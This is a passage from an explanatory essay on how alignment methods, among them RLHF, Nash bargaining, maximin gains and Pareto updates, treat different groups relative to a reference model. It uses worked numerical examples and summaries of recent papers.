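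An explicit constraint solves this, but it requires developers to know which group each comparison came from. In a controlled experiment, *Procedural Fairness Failures* trained on separate rewards for different kinds of preference, which narrowed the gaps between groups and improved accuracy. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) maximises one objective subject to thresholds on the others, and keeps the KL penalty. If each objective were one group's reward and each threshold were that group's reward under the reference model, the thresholds would form a Pareto baseline.

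### Where each method puts zero

People's comparisons depend only on the difference between two rewards, so the data can't determine where zero is. Averaging doesn't require knowing this. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) justifies averaging with Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that, under certain conditions, a society's preferences must follow the sum of its members' utilities. Averaging doesn't protect any individual group.

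The Nash product needs a zero point from which to measure each party's reward. Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, first used the reward from the worst answer that party could get, and mentioned the reference model's reward as an alternative. A later version adds a fixed constant to everyone's rewards, large enough to make them all positive. The constant doesn't affect the comparisons that the rewards predict, but it can change which model has the highest Nash product.

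For example, suppose one answer is worth 0.9 to the first group and 0.2 to the second, and another is worth 0.5 to both. The products are 0.18 and 0.25, so the second answer wins. Adding 1 to every reward changes the products to 2.28 and 2.25, so the first answer wins. With a very large constant, maximizing the Nash product leads to almost the same choices as maximizing the average. Zhong and colleagues prove a bound on how close their method gets to the highest possible Nash product when data are limited. They don't prove that every group does better than under the reference model.

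A third approach is to help the worst-off group, but this can hurt the others. Moving two groups' rewards from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.3) raises the lowest reward but cuts the first group's by two thirds. Measuring each group's gain from the reference model avoids this problem. Keeping the reference model gives every group a gain of zero, so the model with the largest minimum gain can't leave any group worse off than under the reference model.

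Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, prove a guarantee of this kind for models that predict people's incomes. Their fallback is a simple predictor, such as one that guesses the average income for everyone. They apply the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, defining each group's largest possible gain as what it would gain from a model built only for that group.

In one test, Han and colleagues predicted the incomes of workers in North Dakota from age alone. Age is about ten times more useful for predicting the incomes of non-white workers than those of white workers. A standard method that minimises the largest shortfall from each group's best model captured 82% of the possible gain for non-white workers, but it did worse than the simple predictor for white workers, with a gain of −74%. Han and colleagues' method gave both groups 57% of their possible gain. Large differences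 between groups were common. In 26% of 400 combinations of state, feature and way of dividing workers into two groups, one group had more than twice as much to gain as the other.

*Projection Optimization* (2025) gives each group a target set of acceptable results and trains a language model to minimise the distance from those sets. If the targets were the groups' rewards under the reference model, that model would already meet them all, so the best solution would have no shortfall. With more ambitious targets, training might leave one group worse off than under the reference model to bring another closer to its target.

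Equality between groups is a separate test. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares an adaptive rule for combining groups' rewards with taking their minimum, average or maximum. It scores fairness from 0 to 1, where 1 means all groups get identical rewards. The starting model scored between 0.83 and 0.98, while the adaptive rule scored about 0.99 and also gave strong results for the worst-off group. The fairness score alone can't show that every group gained, because a model that made all groups equally badly off would also score 1.

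### When almost everyone ends up below the reference

RLHF guarantees that the average learned reward won't fall, but people's average utility still can. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how large this problem can get. They divide the best average utility available within a given distance of the reference model by the average utility a training method achieves. The method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take, so a perfect method has a distortion of 1.

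They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that someone comparing two answers chooses the better one with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in utility))

The larger β is, the more reliably people choose what they prefer. Some distortion is unavoidable because choices are a poor guide to how much people care. If β is 10, someone who would gain 1 from the better answer chooses it 99.995% of the time, and someone who would gain only half as much still chooses it 99.3% of the time.

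Gölz and colleagues give an example with three answers, a, b and c. For β = 10, these numbers fit their construction:

| Answer | One person in 4,000 | Everyone else | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0.00025 |
| c | 0 | 1 | almost 1 |

The reference model gives a and b about half the time each, and c so rarely that the distance limit prevents training from making it noticeably more common. But nearly all the comparisons involve c. Because of the tiny minority, b beats c about 3 times in 10,000, while a beats c about 2.5 times in 10,000. The learned reward therefore ranks b above a, and the tuned model gives b almost every time.

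Average utility falls from 0.05 under the reference model to 0.00025, although answer a would have raised it to 0.1. All but one person in 4,000 are worse off than before training. Without the distance limit, the model would have given answer c, and nearly everyone would have been very happy with it.

This worst case depends on people comparing answers very different from those the reference model usually gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers match the model's usual ones. In general, they show that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β with a distance limit, but no faster than β² without one.

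An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback avoids the exponential growth. It looks for a model whose answers win, on average, at least half of comparisons against any other model within the distance limit. For β = 10, it always achieves at least about a fifth of the best average utility. The reference model is itself within the distance limit, so the tuned model must at least tie with it. That makes the reference model a baseline for the population as a whole, but a group making up 40% of the population could still be worse off than under the reference model.

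Gölz and colleagues consider high average utility a minimal requirement and don't test whether each group gains. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) comes closer to such a test by separating the total welfare that RLHF loses from each person's gain or loss. However, it compares RLHF with the choices that would maximise total welfare, not with the reference model.

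### Helping everyone at every step

Training consists of many small updates, and developers could require each one to help everybody. In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025), each update improves every objective, until no small change can improve them all. *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026) also aims to improve all objectives at once, while taking account of how quickly each is converging. *Nash Gradient Aggregation as Risk Budgeting* (2026) analyses a method that chooses each update by Nash bargaining, with each task's gain measured from its current level.

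These methods move the baseline forward with every update. If each update really helps everyone, the final model is also better for everyone than the reference model. The papers apply the idea to objectives or tasks, but a developer could use one objective for each group.

*Beyond Compromise* (2026) argues that such a strict rule can leave training stuck at a poor result. Its method allows an update to hurt one preference if most of the others gain enough. Jenny's two moral choices had the same structure, since each failed when tested separately but they passed when tested together. But if developers test only individual updates and allow some to fail, there is no guarantee that a group hurt by one update will recover. Comparing the finished model with the reference model would allow temporary losses and still protect every group.

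### Bargaining without utilities

People often can't put a number on how much they like something, but they can say whether they prefer it to what they have. Murthy, Karabag and Topcu (2024), in *Sequential Resource Trading Using Comparison-Based Gradient Estimation*, use only such answers. One party offers small trades, such as coffee for milk, and the other accepts or rejects them. Each rejection rules out some of the directions in which the second party might want to change its holdings. Because both parties must benefit from every trade, their initial holdings are a true Pareto baseline. The algorithm either finds a trade that helps both or receives enough rejections in a row to show that no trade can help both by more than a small amount.

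Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, treat the starting point very differently. In their example, two people choose a number between 0 and 1, and one wants 0 while the other wants 1. If a mediator knows only which direction each person wants to move and weights both equally, the directions cancel out and the number stays where the talks began. Gupta and colleagues consider this unfair. Their algorithm gives more weight to whoever is further from their favourite outcome, so it always ends at 1/2.

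If the talks begin at 0.9, the person who wants 1 is worse off at 1/2. No move from 0.9 helps both people, so an algorithm that may not leave either of them worse off than at the start would have to stay there. This is the same disagreement as the one over present holdings, because moving to 1/2 is fair only if nobody has a claim to the starting point.

With this algorithm, nobody can gain by exaggerating how much they care. In a simulation with ten agents, squaring the costs of half of them skewed the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions in their favour but left the algorithm's solution unchanged. But people could still gain by lying about what they want. If the range ran from 0 to 2, someone who wanted 1 could claim to want 2, and the algorithm would stop at exactly 1.

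Gupta and colleagues also simulated ten investors sharing a fund, in 100 scenarios. They measured how well yes-or-no comparisons could replace exact knowledge of the investors' preferred directions, not whether every investor did better than at the start. *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (2025) adapts the algorithm to train a model on several tasks, and each round of bargaining starts from no change.

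### A perfectly aligned model as the yardstick

Some researchers use a baseline much better than any existing model. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask when a user who deals with several badly aligned AI systems can do as well as with one perfectly aligned system. For example, suppose each drug company offers doctors an AI that favours the company's own drugs. If all the relevant companies take part, these biases can cancel out, so that the average of the AIs' goals matches the doctor's. Competition can then give the doctor nearly everything a perfectly aligned AI would.

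To test whether such averages exist, they used a language model's judgements of 1,000 ethical scenarios to stand in for a person's values. They then created up to 100 imperfect copies by rewording the model's instructions. The best weighted mixture of the copies was much closer to the original than any single copy was. The same was true of film ratings and people's answers to opinion surveys.

A second paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), extends the theory to many users with different goals. Each user's benchmark is the best result they could get from an AI that was perfectly aligned with them and used only information available to every company. This test applies to each user rather than the average, and it is much stricter than beating the reference model.

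If companies can offer each user a different model, every user gets close to this yardstick in every equilibrium, as long as each user's goals are roughly a weighted mixture of what the companies want from that user. This condition isn't enough if each company must offer everyone the same model. A company might then withhold information from everybody to stop a few users from acting on it, and in the worst case the models reveal almost nothing useful. A stronger condition, together with some further assumptions, restores the guarantee, but in tests on opinion surveys, the stronger condition fitted the data with errors about 40% larger.

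Personalisation also limits how much one user can affect another. If someone with unusual preferences joins the market, existing users keep their guarantees when models are personalised but can lose them when everyone shares a model. In the theory, though, each user's utility depends only on the state of the world and that user's own actions. Gregg and Jeff don't fit this assumption because they care about what happens to heretics, and they would still object to other people's chatbots if they had their own.
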